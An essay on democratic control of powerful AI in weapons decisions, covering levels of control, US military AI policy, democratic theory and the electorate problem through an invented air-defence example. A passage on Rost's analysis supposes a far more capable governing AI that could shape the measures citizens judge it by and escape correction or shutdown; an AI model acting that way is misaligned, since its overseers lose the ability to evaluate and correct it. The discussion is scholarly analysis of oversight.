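# Democratic Control of Powerful AI: Legitimacy, the Electorate and Decisions on Weapons

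## What would be controlled, and what counts as control

Democratic control of powerful AI is the proposal that the public should hold power over what the most capable AI systems may do. Control of a decision is democratic when people who count as equals hold power over it at some essential stage, directly or through representatives. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, taken from the philosophers Christiano and Bajaj, and distinguishes it from a looser usage in which "democratising" AI means making it open and accessible. A free chatbot on every phone would satisfy the looser usage but give its users no say over how it behaves.

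Weapons are a hard case for the proposal, because decisions about them can kill people and governments keep much about those decisions secret. Militaries already use AI in war. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and on many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, software takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. The Pentagon has used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, in the war against Iran. No binding international rules cover autonomous weapons specifically. Nearly 100 countries pressed for them at United Nations talks in Geneva in November 2026, but the talks required unanimity, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The delegates gave themselves two more years to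 draft proposals, which may be optional. For now each state sets its own limits, so it matters who within the state sets them.

### What an AI system can decide about weapons

Here, a "decision" by an AI system means an output that determines or influences what happens with a weapon. The word does not imply that the software has a will or a motive. It covers four kinds of output, which differ greatly in how directly they lead to harm.

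The most remote case is help with weapons research. Someone asks a general-purpose model how to make a nerve agent, and the model answers or refuses. The developer shaped that response for every user during training.

In target recommendation, software sifts sensor data and proposes what to strike, and an officer accepts or rejects the proposal. Specialists describe this officer as "in the loop" because nothing happens until a person acts. A person "on the loop" only monitors the system, which proceeds unless that person stops it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US military targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's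 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's reply can both be true, since the passage on AI comes from a chapter about the future of targeting.

An AI could also be allowed to fire without human approval. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American policy better known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes this from a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation counts as a specific group. A missile sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group. A drone that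 steers itself over the last 500 metres towards a target its pilot picked would also count as semi-autonomous. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means a person can interrupt them before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The fourth kind is advice on nuclear use. A system might sort warning data or lay out options for a leader who has minutes to choose. The leader still gives the order, but has little time to check what the software left out.

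A vote to ban "autonomous weapons" in the American sense would cover only the third of these kinds. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and a writer for the legal site Just Security complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much of the software that recommends targets under weapons rules, but it would not cover the chemist's question to a chatbot.

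### Four levels of decision

State A, an invented country with 10 million voters, must decide whether an AI-run air-defence system may fire without human approval. Neighbouring State B lies under the interception zone, so debris and stray interceptors would fall on its people. The system would probably be shooting at missiles and aircraft from State C, a rival. A large salvo may get through if an officer has to approve every launch, but without that approval the system may one day shoot down an airliner.

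Before any of this, A had to choose whether to develop or buy such a system. Democratic control of development is the power to refuse a project. Such choices are rare and slow, and they are made through budgets and laws. A parliament can vote on them, and so could the whole electorate.

The question about human approval is one of general rules. Other rules at this level would set which objects the software may treat as targets, how certain an identification must be, and whether the system may shoot over B's territory. Control at this level means deciding how the rules are worded. This is harder than approving or rejecting a project, because the people in control have to understand what a given wording would let the software do.

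Deployment is another separate matter. The same system under the same rules could stand along the border with C all year, or guard the capital only after an attack has begun. Democratic control of deployment would mean giving permission to deploy the system in a particular place for a set period. This soon conflicts with the need for secrecy, because C learns whatever A's voters learn about where the batteries are.

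An electorate cannot vote on each use of force, such as the response to an incoming missile. Voters can control a launch only indirectly, through rules they approved earlier and an official who must answer for it later.

Anyone who claims that a weapon is "under democratic control" should therefore say which level of control they mean. A's voters might approve the purchase by a large majority while generals write the rules. Or the voters might write strict rules themselves, but the government might then switch the system on somewhere the voters had never considered.

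### Electorate, mandate and legitimacy

Suppose A holds a referendum and 6 million people vote yes. The electorate, which political theorists also call the demos, is everyone entitled to vote on the decision, here 10 million people. Nobody in B or C belongs to it, though under some principles the electorate would include everyone whose interests the decision affects, or everyone it binds.

A mandate is an authorisation from an electorate that states what may happen, who may do it, within what limits and for how long. For example, an electorate would give a mandate by agreeing that the air force may let the system fire without approval, at uncrewed missiles only, over A's own territory, for two years. A bare yes to "Should the system be allowed to fire by itself?" would not be enough. Ovadya and colleagues use the related term "remit" for the question that goes into a democratic process and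 sets its scope. A mandate is the result of that process, if the process has the power to authorise anything.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others must accept. Whether people *believe* that the decider has this right is a separate question, though the two are easily confused. Ovadya and colleagues list public buy-in to a process's legitimacy as one condition for its success, which is a fact about belief. President Trump also appealed to belief in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his order on AI in national security. He called the US military one of the most trusted institutions in American life, and attributed that trust to an unbroken chain of command and accountability from the democratic process down to the men and women who carry out the mission. A survey could test whether the military is trusted, but even 90 percent approval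 would not settle whether such a chain gives anyone the right to let software fire, which is a matter for argument.

### Consultation, authorisation and accountability

The public's share of power also comes in degrees, which Ovadya and colleagues arrange as a ladder modelled on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At the bottom, a single authority, such as a company or a ministry, decides alone. On the first rung, the authority asks the public and then decides what to do with the answer. In State A, the defence ministry might convene a citizens' assembly, a group of residents picked by lottery to hear evidence and deliberate, and then not act on its advice. On the second rung, the assembly's wording takes effect by default, unless the ministry amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand. On the third, the wording binds the ministry if it is feasible and within the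 remit. On the fourth, the ministry commits itself in advance to a binding process whenever a specified condition occurs, for instance before any software update that adds a new class of target. At the top, democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

The first rung is consultation. From the third rung up, the public gives binding authorisation beforehand. The second could work as either in practice, depending on how freely the ministry uses its veto. Ovadya and colleagues do not claim that a higher rung is always better, because a binding process with ill-informed or unrepresentative participants commits everyone to a bad decision. They also allow a binding decision to lapse, for example after two years or once a model passes some benchmark, which seems sensible for weapons whose software keeps changing.

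Accountability, by contrast, comes after officials have acted, when they must explain themselves to people who can correct, punish or replace them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a recent case. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps to teach those tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Voters would want to know these things, and a referendum would not have revealed them. But the auditors looked at only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early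 stage, and they could only recommend changes. An audit also cannot undo harm, so accountability prevents harm only to the extent that officials expect it and act differently beforehand.

Democratic control can also be direct or representative. A referendum in A would be direct control, because the electorate itself would decide the question. A vote in A's parliament would be representative. The citizens' assembly falls between the two, because its members are ordinary voters who decide on behalf of millions of others. One drawback of representation is that a single vote covers every issue. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that after the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats were about to take over both chambers of Congress and had pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon. Their voters had chosen candidates on many issues,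 so the result can hardly count as a mandate on autonomous weapons.

### Who decides now

In the United States, which publishes more about this than most countries, power over AI and weapons lies with three sorts of institution.

Developers are the first to exercise control. A developer writes a model specification (some companies call theirs a constitution), which sets out the rules it trains a model to follow, and contractual usage terms, which set out what customers may do with the model. The public has no vote on either unless the company offers one. This power has become contested in military work, most openly in a 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge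 and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of at most a year. The wording plainly covers a company that cuts off access during a war, but it is less clear whether it covers a refusal that the company trained into the model before delivery.

The armed forces decide through the chain of command and through internal policy, above all Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that fire by themselves or require a human to approve each shot, though people often think it does one or the other. The word "appropriate" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and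 Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 instead of clarifying it. Allies have their own formulas, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three in use among Australia's coalition partners.

The directive does require three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps within the time and area its commander intends, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or anything that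 is not a weapon system.

Certain defensive systems are also exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that target equipment in local defence against sudden or massed attacks on a manned base, ship or similar platform. A battery that shoots down missiles aimed at one of State A's air bases, while an officer watches, ready to switch it off, would probably qualify. A shield that covers the whole country and reaches across the border into State B is hard to call local defence, and without a supervising officer it would not qualify at all. Even where the review applies, everyone who conducts it is an appointed official or a serving officer, answerable to the voters only through the secretary and the president.

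In the June memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, which CSIS says is the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. The deadline passed in early September, but in early December 2026 the January 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public one. The targeting doctrine revised in April is harder for the public to get. It is unclassified, but NDTV reports that the newest edition the public can read is the outdated one from 2018. Voters would have had to learn about the doctrine's passage on AI initiating actions from a journalist before they could hold anyone to account for it.

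Legislatures act through law and money. Congress could write rules for autonomous weapons into statute, and a Senate panel had approved some by July 2026, though a panel's approval does not make law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command shows the limits of this power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command that September as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. A new command of this rank needs authorisation by statute. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, in which the project's leaders planned to confer with Congress by the end of December. If no legislation came, the memo said, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as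 necessary". It is unclear how much existing authorities would allow, but the officials evidently planned to continue even if Congress did nothing.

Congress's control over money is harder to work around. For fiscal year 2027, the administration wanted to finance much of its drone expansion ($53.6 billion) through reconciliation, a fast-track procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a Senate appropriators' bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the defence money requested in this way into the ordinary annual budget. The bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems and $35.6 billion for air and missile defence. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee justified this approach by the need for steady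 funding. A side effect is more democratic control, because Congress could refuse the money every year. Still, a budget mostly determines what the military can afford. The Senate bill adds $170 million for missile-defence software, and a legislator could vote for that sum without considering whether the software should be able to launch an interceptor by itself.

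## Why democratic control might be required, and the case against it

Philosophers defend democracy in two main ways. Some argue that a society owes its members an equal share of power, whatever they do with it. Others argue that sharing power leads to better decisions. The difference matters for State A's rule on whether its air-defence system may fire without human approval. If the argument from equality is sound, voters should control that rule even if the generals would write a better one. If only the argument from results is sound, voters lose their claim to control it if the generals would decide better.

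### Equality and freedom from arbitrary power

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, starts from the claim that justice requires institutions to advance everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that takes, and their judgment is limited. They still have to live under one set of rules, so somebody's judgment must prevail. Christiano infers that equality has to be public, which means that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. An equal vote meets this requirement, but a wise general who privately gave everyone's safety the same weight would not, because nobody outside his office could tell. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarizes the conclusion that democracies have a right to rule because no other arrangement satisfies both equality and publicity.

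That last step is open to doubt because flipping a coin or drawing lots also upholds political equality, as Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*. Hardly anyone in A would accept a coin toss to decide whether software may open fire, presumably because reasons play no part in the result. So the argument from equality seems to need to appeal to the quality of the decisions as well. Christiano partly accepts this, since he thinks there would be no case for democracy if people did not need a state to provide justice and basic security.

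Philip Pettit's argument rests on the idea that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere arbitrarily in her life, even if they never do. A slave with a kind owner is therefore still unfree. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) reports Pettit's condition for a state to avoid dominating its citizens, which is that they must have "equally shared control" over those in power. Without such control, A's generals would dominate the population by commanding a weapon that can fire over its towns, however careful they were.

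As van Buuren notes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Pettit's account of democratic control also includes ways of contesting decisions between elections, such as the separation of powers, public inquiries, ombudsmen and tribunals. Pettit's premises therefore support accountability after the fact as well as a vote beforehand, so the remedy need not be a referendum. The same premises also create a problem for A, because the people of neighbouring State B live under the same interceptors and no vote in A gives them any control.

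### Whether a majority knows better

Hélène Landemore defends democracy for its results, arguing that deliberation among people who think in different ways outperforms individual experts, however capable. Missile engineers who trained together may well overlook the same things. An airline pilot in a citizens' assembly might ask what the software does about a broken transponder, and a farmer near the border might ask where the debris lands. Her argument depends on people talking to one another, so it supports an assembly better than a referendum in which most people vote after reading a leaflet.

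An older argument needs no deliberation at all. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each of n voters (an odd number) independently has a probability p of choosing the right one. The majority is right whenever more than half of the voters are, so its probability of being right is

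P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, adding up the terms from 51 to 101 gives about 84 percent. With 1,001 such voters the figure passes 99.9 percent. A large crowd of barely competent voters can be almost infallible.

The same calculation counts against democracy when p is below one half. If each of the 101 voters is right 45 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. The theorem supports a vote only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong on the question being decided.

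The assumption that voters judge independently is fragile where weapons are concerned. Most of what A's voters know about the system comes from their own government, and the rival State C would try to mislead them all at once. Suppose that four times out of five the public information is sound and each voter is right 60 percent of the time. The other time, a false report misleads everybody and each voter is right only 35 percent of the time. The average voter is still right 55 percent of the time, but the majority of 101 is now right about 78 percent of the time, instead of the 84 percent expected if they judged independently. Even with all 10 million voters the figure is only 80 percent, because a large electorate almost certainly gets the answer wrong whenever the false report circulates. Experts have this problem too, since five generals who read the same faulty intelligence summary will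 probably make the same mistake.

The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer. There is a right answer to whether a radar track is an airliner, but there may not be one to how much risk to airliners A should accept in return for fewer missile hits, or at least not one that anybody could check.

### The case for letting those who know decide

If voters are often wrong, perhaps better-informed people should decide. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, called this guardianship, and many philosophers now call it epistocracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that the people who know them should rule, so the elite should rule.

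Jason Brennan's version relies more on the faults of voters than on the merits of experts. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, reports his view that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote, and that rule by the well-informed is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. A vote is a share of power over other people, and on this view incompetence is a reason to withhold it. A voter in A who has never heard that air defences sometimes hit airliners, for example, helps to impose that risk on every passenger. Withholding the vote for incompetence does not imply that experts are entitled to rule, just as a patient may refuse an incompetent surgeon without conceding that the best surgeon may operate on anyone. But somebody has to decide who is competent. In A the obvious choice would be the defence ministry, which holds the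 relevant facts and keeps many of them secret, but it also has an interest in the result.

According to Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, as Marmor explains it in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, people should comply with an authority if they are likely to do better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. They might do better because the authority knows more or is better placed to coordinate everyone. They don't have to understand its reasoning, so expert bodies, and perhaps machines, seem able to meet this test. Democracy, too, is legitimate on this view only if it leads, on the whole, to good government. Marmor finds this too narrow and argues that legitimacy depends on fairness as well as on sound decisions. If he is right, a general's record of good decisions strengthens his claim to decide but is not enough to establish it.

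A critic can also accept existing democratic institutions but oppose adding more democratic control over AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks the call rests on weak grounds, and he would leave the work to existing political institutions instead of adding another layer of bureaucracy. This is persuasive for a spam filter, whose developer does not rule anyone, but less so for weapons, since firing one is among the most coercive things a state can do. It also leaves open whether anyone has authorised the most powerful systems. *Lecture I* (2024) asks on what basis AI companies could consider themselves democratically authorised to build them. Himmelreich's concern about bureaucracy still has some force, because a democracy already has a parliament, and a separate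 assembly for AI might duplicate its work or give it an excuse to do less. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, though they grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

### Whether knowing better makes anyone the boss

David Estlund agrees with epistocrats that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with Caplan, he argues that economists may know best, but that some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and that this alone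 defeats the economists' claim to extra votes.

Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He added that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too and that some bosses can be legitimate. He defends majority rule by comparing it with epistocracy, which places certain people formally and permanently above others, whereas a voter who loses one vote may win the next. Landa and Pevnick (2019) object that this argument may defend direct democracy but does not extend to representative democracy. This is a serious gap for decisions about weapons, since parliaments, presidents and their appointees make most of them.

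Suppose that A's adviser is an AI system far more capable than any voter. Estlund's reply does not depend on the gap in knowledge being small. A wider gap makes it more plausible that the adviser knows the answers, but not that knowing them gives it a right to rule. It does, however, make his test of acceptability easier to pass. If a system had identified 100,000 radar tracks without an error, in trials that anyone could inspect, a citizen who still doubted its skill at identifying aircraft would hardly be reasonable. A might then have good grounds to bind itself to the system's identifications. But no trial could produce a similar record on how much danger to airliners is acceptable for a given level of protection for cities, and reasonable citizens could go on objecting on that question. Estlund's reply is therefore strongest where a decision depends on values, as rules on the use of force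 usually do.

Democratic control also faces a practical threat. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, but only with warnings about its limits. The program could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost argues that this distinction holds only while judges can still exercise independent judgment. If A's voters could not check any part of the system's advice, they would no longer control the decision, even though they still voted on it.

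### An authority that nobody can follow

Rost mainly considers a hypothetical AI that governs and is far more capable than any human institution. A constitution confines it to a limited domain, such as checking compliance with treaties, and human institutions can override it and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost assumes it at least tries to fulfil its mandate. He asks whether it could meet political theorists' conditions for legitimate power, and argues that these conditions presuppose "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

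John Rawls, for example, required rulers to justify power with reasons that all citizens can assess, but citizens could not follow the AI's reasons. Jürgen Habermas wanted law to come from discussion among free and equal citizens, and the AI would take no part in that discussion. Christiano requires people to recognise that their institutions treat them as equals, which they might be unable to tell. Pettit requires people to contest arbitrary interference, but they might not know which interference was arbitrary. Landemore's argument for diverse groups may not extend to a mind unlike any human one.

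Rost calls Raz's theory the most promising path to legitimacy because it asks citizens to judge a record instead of a chain of reasoning. But to judge the record, they would have to know what would have happened otherwise, and a sufficiently capable system could shape the measures they judge it by. So he finds difficulties in every theory he examines, though he doesn't claim that they all fail. Raz's test is hard to apply even to much simpler weapons software, because large missile attacks are rare. A might own its system for decades without enough of a record to judge.

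If citizens cannot follow an AI system's reasons merely because the system is opaque, better tools for inspecting it might solve the problem. But if the reasoning itself is incomprehensible, people could see every step and still not understand it. Rost thinks that only incomprehensibility would be a structural failure of legitimacy. Opacity can still reduce public acceptance of a system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct.

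Besides legitimacy and non-domination, Rost tests whether the system would be accountable, whether people could correct it or shut it down, whether its authority would stay limited, and whether government could survive its failure. He finds structural failures in four of the six. Better institutions might limit the system's authority and prevent one breakdown from causing all of government to fail, but he thinks legitimacy and non-domination require new ideas in political theory. He also argues that the checks would fail together, because they would all depend on the same overseers being able to evaluate a far more capable AI. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them.

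Rost's analysis is conceptual and concerns an imaginary system, and he directs an organisation that studies the governance of such systems. He acknowledges the objection that tests drawn from democratic theory might be bound to fail a ruler of this kind. He answers that the same tests give varied results for central banks, sentencing software and the European Commission. That shows the tests can distinguish between existing institutions, but they could still be biased against a ruler unlike any human. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) takes a harder line than Rost, arguing that an AI is extremely unlikely ever to be a justified authority, even if engineers solve the safety problems, and that the aim should be to prevent anyone from deploying all-powerful systems.

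### Nuclear weapons and consent

Political theorists had already faced a choice between consent and expertise over nuclear weapons. In *Controlling nuclear weapons*, Dahl (1985) argued that decisions about these weapons had escaped the democratic process. He thought no other policy area offered a stronger case for guardianship (rule by a specially qualified minority), because few subjects are as complex and none has such large consequences, but he rejected guardianship even there. *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture Dahl drew from the book, examines whether guardians could have the moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue they would need.

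Nuclear policy raises moral questions, such as whether deterrence is permissible, which targets are acceptable, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl sees no reason to think strategists answer these questions better than other people do, and suspects that specialising may dull their moral sense. He also doubts their practical judgment. For example, as late as 1982, the American air-defence command's warning centre lacked a reliable emergency power supply. Experts who lack virtue might also pursue their own interests, and voters could not remove them.

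Dahl's best argument concerns risk. One strategy might offer a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely but kill almost every American if it failed. Another might make war much more likely but kill only about a quarter of the population. Experts can guess at the probabilities, but Dahl holds that choosing between the gambles is not a question expertise can answer. This argument applies to an AI adviser too, because it does not depend on human failings. His doubts about technical knowledge apply less easily to AI since, as Rost points out, a superintelligent system might know what no human guardian could. Dahl also defends democracy on the grounds that people learn from their mistakes, but this argument fits nuclear weapons badly because few people may be left to learn after a nuclear war.

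Dahl argued against rule by guardians. Elaine Scarry's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) goes further, claiming that nuclear weapons cannot be compatible with consent. She sets out her premises in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*. She argues that a social contract exists to prevent injury, which it does by spreading the power to injure among many people. The American Constitution restrains war by requiring Congress to declare it and citizens to be willing to fight it. Scarry says that soldiers "ratify" a war, and that the Confederacy lost the Civil War partly because 250,000 of its soldiers deserted. She calls nuclear weapons "out of ratio", meaning that very few people can kill very many, so the population has no part in authorising their use. She concludes that a country must choose between the weapons and democracy.

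*Bomb Control*, a mixed 2015 review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds this choice too simple. If the United States took its land-based missiles off high alert, a president would have time to consult Congress, and its submarines could still retaliate. The reviewer adds that Scarry overlooks the Roman Republic, which allowed a constitutional dictator in emergencies, and the cut in the world's warheads from more than 60,000 in the late 1980s to about 10,000.

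Van Buuren argues that one-person control and much of the secrecy around nuclear weapons result from strategies that require fast, certain retaliation, and that a state could adopt a different strategy. Under any strategy, though, a nuclear war may destroy the institutions that would hold anyone to account for it, and the weapons threaten people all over the world who have no vote in the state that owns them. Van Buuren therefore agrees with Scarry that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, but thinks that governments could still make nuclear policy much more democratic. Even then, voters could not openly consent to a bluff, because saying that they want their government to threaten nuclear use but never carry it out would weaken the threat. For the same reason, a candidate who would never launch would have to appear willing to do so.

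Most AI weapons are not out of ratio in this way. An interceptor battery cannot destroy State B, and State A's institutions would survive the battery's worst mistake, so voters could still hold someone responsible. Scarry's point about soldiers applies better to AI weapons. A government that can fight with autonomous drones needs fewer people who are willing to fight, and this check on the government weakens as drones do more of the fighting.

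### Whether a vote can make a wrongful strike right

Suppose that in an honest vote on a clear question, 6 million of A's 10 million voters approve a rule that lets the system shoot at anything that crosses the border from B, including airliners. Shooting down an airliner full of civilians would still be wrong. Voters can accept a risk to themselves, and perhaps impose a fair share of it on the 4 million who voted no, but they cannot waive the passengers' right not to be killed. The American Catholic bishops, whose 1983 letter on nuclear war Dahl discusses, condemned retaliation against enemy cities, even after an attack on American ones, because it would kill innocent people. That reason would still hold if the public had approved the retaliation.

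Legitimacy concerns who may decide, and justice concerns what they decide. A's parliament might legitimately adopt a rule that puts too much of the risk from falling debris on one poor province. The province would have a just complaint and good reason to campaign for a change, but officers would probably still have to follow the rule in the meantime. A colonel who secretly rewrote the rule to share the risk fairly would have made a just rule without any right to make it. Van Buuren defines democracy by its procedures and accepts the uncomfortable result that a state has no specifically democratic duty to abhor the use of nuclear weapons.

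A majority's legitimacy also has limits. Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* argues that public equality is the moral basis of democracy, liberal rights and an economic minimum. A majority that stripped a minority of those rights would therefore deny the principle that gives it authority. This argument protects dissenters within A, but less clearly people in B, because it concerns people who share institutions. People in B may have a claim to a vote if the electorate should include everyone whom a decision affects or binds. Even if they have no such claim, moral and legal prohibitions on killing civilians would still protect them. A vote can settle only which of several permissible rules A adopts.

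### What argument alone can establish

Estlund's argument identifies a missing premise, and Condorcet's gives the conditions under which a conclusion holds. But reasoning alone cannot establish whether A's voters would be right 55 percent of the time about an air-defence rule or only 45, how often the same falsehood would reach all of them, or whether they would restrain their generals or urge them on. Much of the disagreement between Brennan and Landemore is about such facts. The arguments from equality and freedom depend less on them, but neither settles which people must share power equally.

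## Who would count as the electorate

State A's air-defence rule shows how much depends on who shares power. Suppose a vote decides whether the system may fire without human approval. State A has 10 million voters, with 60 percent in favour. State B, where debris would fall, has 6 million, with 25 percent in favour. State C, whose missiles and aircraft the system would shoot at, has 20 million, with 5 percent in favour. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that everyone votes.

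| Electorate | In favour | Total votes | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 6 million | 10 million | 60% | Passes |
| A and B | 7.5 million | 16 million | 46.9% | Fails |
| A, B and C | 8.5 million | 36 million | 23.6% | Fails |
| A and B, with B's votes at half weight | 6.75 million | 13 million | 51.9% | Passes |

Everyone's views stay the same from row to row, so whoever chooses the electorate in this case also chooses the outcome.

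### A vote on who may vote

Frederick Whelan argued that a vote cannot settle who belongs to the electorate, a difficulty he named the boundary problem in 1983. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) quotes his reasoning that democracy is a method by which a group decides, so the group has to exist before anyone can use the method. A vote on who may vote would need an electorate, a vote to choose that electorate would need another, and so on without end.

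Suppose that everyone who favours the system wants A to vote alone, and everyone who opposes it wants B to take part. In a preliminary vote on who should take part, 60 percent of A's voters would choose to vote alone, but 53.1 percent of the voters of A and B combined would choose a joint vote. The preliminary vote therefore does not settle the question, because its result depends on who is allowed to vote in it.

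The economist Joseph Schumpeter was willing to let each society decide who counted as its people. He thought a society could exclude voters by race or sex and still be a democracy, because democracy was only a method. Dahl replied that Britain would then have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. If that conclusion is absurd, some electorates are undemocratic whatever their societies believe, and there must be a standard for judging them that does not come from a vote.

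Song looks for this standard in the reasons for having democracy, above all the equality of persons. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, similarly argues that Whelan conflates an ideal with a decision method. An ideal of how people should share influence might specify who should use a voting procedure, which the procedure itself cannot do. This stops the regress, since nobody needs an electorate to make an argument. In practice, someone still has to act on the argument, and A and B may be convinced by different arguments.

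### Citizens and nations

Most democracies let their citizens vote. Song defends a rule close to this, in which the electorate follows the territory of the state. States enforce the rights that make votes equal in practice, such as free speech, and people who live under the same institutions for a long time come to trust one another enough to compromise. Representatives also need to know in advance whom they answer to. If the electorate changed with every decision, a legislator in A could not tell whether voters in B would later be able to remove her. Song would let other principles adjust the boundary, which could give the vote to foreigners who have settled in A.

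Arrhenius has a good counterexample to the view that only the people of the state should count. In it, the American government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill several people. The victims will be Americans if it tests over Nevada, but Mexicans if it tests beside the Mexican border, where the wind will carry the fallout across. In a referendum, Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border. If only Americans count, this decision is perfectly democratic. A's voters could do much the same by moving the interception zone so that the debris lands in B. Song shares the concern about powerful states but thinks that redrawing the electorate for each decision would reduce political equality overall.

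Territory also does not help define the electorate when people disagree about the territory. Arrhenius points out that a unionist and an Irish nationalist can both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about whether a referendum on Northern Ireland's future should include the voters of Great Britain or those of the Irish Republic.

A nationalist would define the electorate by shared nationality rather than by the border. If most people in A and B spoke one language and regarded themselves as one nation, they would vote together on this view, and the measure would fail. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, objects that sharing a culture with people does not in itself give anyone a claim to share their decisions. She thinks affinity matters as a sign that voting will work, because it tends to bring trust and mutual understanding. A nationalist could reply that this is reason enough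 to let each nation vote separately, since a joint vote between hostile peoples would only count how many there are of each. But that reply concerns whether a joint vote would go well, and does not explain why people who live under the debris should have no say in where it falls.

### Everyone whom the decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, as Dahl put it in 1970, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He called this very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it could extend the vote beyond a country's borders. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts his story of a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

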